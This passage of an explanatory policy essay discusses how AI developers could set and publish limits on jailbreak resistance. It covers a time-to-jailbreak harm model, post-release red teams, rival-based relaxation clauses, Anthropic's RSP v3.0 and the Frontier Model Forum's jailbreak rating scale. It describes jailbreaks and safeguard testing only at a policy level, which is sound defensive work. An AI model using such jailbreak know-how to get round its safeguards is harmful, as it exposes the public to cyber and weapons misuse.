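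The shape of f(t) is also a guess. In this example, the number of people still working falls by the same proportion every month. If a few attackers were far more determined than the rest, slowing jailbreaks would deter fewer of them. Besides saving time, the model may let someone finish a project they could never have finished alone.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can err on the side of caution, for example by choosing red-teamers who are better at jailbreaking than most novices, paying them for success, and excluding people who would profit from the model's release. But too much caution at every step would make a fairly safe model look dangerous, and Clymer and colleagues warn that this could burden companies unnecessarily.

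A range of estimates would still be useful. If safeguards had to last between 5 and 15 hours per answer under any plausible set of guesses, a developer whose safeguards lasted 10 minutes would know that they were inadequate. If they lasted nine hours, the developer would have much less reason to be confident about whether they were adequate.

### When the estimate changes

A tolerance based on hours also needs a plan for when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, getting an answer with the jailbreak might then take almost no time, and the only delay left would be the half hour lost to bans. If the jailbreak stayed available, the harm added by the model would eventually rise to about $1.1 billion a year, regardless of what the red team had measured before release.

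Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep a red team working after release, with access to whatever an attacker could find online or buy. In their simulation, risk took three months to rise above the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because people carrying out long projects needed time to use it. A developer that always fixed the problem or restricted the model within a month would stay below the limit.

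That margin depends on the kind of attack. Clymer and colleagues say their method fits projects that take many requests over days or weeks. Building a biological weapon matches that description better than some cyberattacks do. If a few answers can cause serious harm within a day, even a quick fix may come too late. Cyberattacks can also take many different routes, so it is hard to choose test requests that represent them all. One solution is to test requests that are especially easy to jailbreak, assuming that safeguards good enough for those will also work for the others.

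The developer can also reduce the possible damage, for example by using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which Clymer and colleagues mention. This would lower D or the chance that an attack works, so the developer could tolerate somewhat easier jailbreaks under the same limit on harm.

### Relaxing because rivals do

The calculation assumes that attackers without this model would have no comparable AI help. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers already have that help. Some developers have said they may take this into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that year that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

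OpenAI would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the risk had changed, announced the adjustment, and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The invented numbers illustrate the argument for such a clause. Suppose attackers can jailbreak a rival's equally capable model in 30 minutes per answer. They will cause an expected $970 million of harm a year even if the first developer sells nothing. If jailbreaking the first developer's model takes five times as long, attackers will use the rival's model, and the extra refusals will protect nobody from them. If the first developer copies the rival's safeguards, it adds no harm by this measure.

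But each developer can point to the other and claim to add no harm, while the public bears $970 million of expected harm a year. If both made jailbreaks take 5.5 hours, that harm would fall to $183 million a year. A developer that considers only the harm it adds will overlook this reduction, which is why advocates of a common floor want a rule that covers every developer.

A clause like OpenAI's is easier to defend when the rival's model can do the same dangerous task, so the developer should compare the models on that task rather than by a general ranking. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment would let outsiders check the comparison.

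Anthropic changed its policy for a similar reason on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

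Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says in its July 2026 policy that this situation hasn't yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. It also promises to follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

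The obvious objection is that each company can now wait for the others. A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are going ahead, but this reasoning makes pausing look pointless in that situation. The company that wants to continue also judges whether its rivals are careful enough. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but recommended that the company reverse part of the version 3.0 changes.

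The change may matter less for jailbreaks than it sounds. Anthropic can run a weapons classifier without pausing anything, and it plans to keep its existing weapons protections whatever rivals do. But it now says it can't guarantee that it will always meet its recommendations for the industry, because attackers keep adapting. That is honest, since Anthropic doesn't think anyone can stop every jailbreak, but it leaves open how many failures are acceptable.

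The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This requirement is closer to the expected-cost rule than to a fixed limit on harm. A very useful model could justify more risk than a less useful one, and Anthropic could accept more jailbreaks because a stricter setting would block too much good work. This reasoning is acceptable, but readers would need to see how much weight Anthropic gives to each benefit and risk.

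### Rating individual jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The framework is still a draft, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21.

Developers score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

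- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak improves on what attackers can already do. A 3 means that the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack it works for. A 0 means one specific action or target, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and supervision it needs. A jailbreak scores 3 if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort.
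- Ease of discovery is how easily an attacker can find it. It scores 0 if the search needs a great deal of money, special access or specialized infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. They combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. This makes sense because an easy, well-known jailbreak is harmless if it offers nothing new. For example, attackers can already pay someone to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, so a jailbreak that helps with an ordinary attack of that kind adds little. A jailbreak that makes the attack much more powerful would score higher.

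A score of 0 for capability gain therefore doesn't mean the request was innocent. The Forum says developers should still handle such cases through their usual policies and security ratings.

Anthropic published a similar draft with partners in July, after the dispute over Fable 5. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar, but had no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the later one.

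| | July draft | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | Five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The jailbreak falls outside the scale's main concern |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences | About the same attack ability as the model without safeguards |
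| Role of capability gain | One of four scores in the sum, unless it is zero | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |

In the July draft, Anthropic intended each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers could raise the final level if a jailbreak had no quick fix or became more dangerous when combined with others, but they couldn't lower it. The draft also reduced the score for capability gain if an expert had to pick a few good answers out of many bad ones.

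The July and November descriptions of the top scores for capability gain could lead to different results. A complete jailbreak of a weak model might restore all of its hacking ability without helping an expert. This jailbreak would score low under the July draft but seems to fit the November description of a 3. The Forum presumably intends the comparison with existing tools to settle such cases, and it could say so in the final version.

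### A moving baseline

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available on the day someone rates it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability discovered in widely used software in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

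This seems right for a known bug, but another company's poor safeguards can also lower the severity score. Strengthening Grok's safeguards could therefore raise the score of a Fable 5 jailbreak, even if Fable itself didn't change.

Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what to block in the first place. In July, it said Fable 5 should refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but that it would rather let Fable 5 find the ones they can. As those other models improve, a blocked request can become permitted. This probably helps defenders, but it also means the limits can loosen without a new calculation of how much total harm is acceptable.

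Ratings would be easier to interpret if they included a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Developers could also give a second score that excludes other companies' jailbroken models from the comparison. If the first score was low and the second high, the problem would need a joint response, even though no single developer was making it much worse.

Neither scale sets a tolerance, because a developer could use one to decide which jailbreak to fix first without limiting how many serious ones it accepts or how long it takes to fix them. To turn the ratings into a tolerance, the Forum could add deadlines, such as one day for a critical jailbreak and a month for a moderate one, and its members could report how often they met them.

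The ratings would also depend on researchers reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report the ones they find. A developer may therefore appear to meet its deadlines for fixing jailbreaks only because it receives few reports.

### What a developer would have to publish

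No developer appears to have published a level of jailbreak resistance derived from a limit on harm. xAI gave a failure rate but didn't estimate the resulting harm. OpenAI defined severe harm without saying how likely it could acceptably be. Anthropic's standard refers to its own earlier system. Some companies may have done better calculations privately, and it is reasonable to keep details secret if they would help someone build a weapon.

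A convincing disclosure could still be short. For one model and one kind of attack, the developer would state how much expected harm it is willing to add each year, the range of attackers it assumes, and the minimum time a jailbreak must take to stay within that limit. It would then report how long red-teamers took and how many false refusals the safeguards caused. An outside auditor could check the published summary against the harmful requests and the expert estimates.

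Because so many inputs are uncertain, a developer could choose a level that customers would accept and then find guesses that justify it. Sending the harm limit and its assumptions to an auditor before testing the safeguards would make this harder. The auditor should also see how the required time changes under more pessimistic guesses.

Later changes would be a better test than the first disclosure. If new evidence doubled the estimated number of attackers, or a new model made dangerous projects much faster, a developer with a real harm limit would recalculate the required time and strengthen its safeguards, or explain why they were already strong enough. When Anthropic loosened Fable's biology safeguards in August and November 2026, its announcements included no such calculation.
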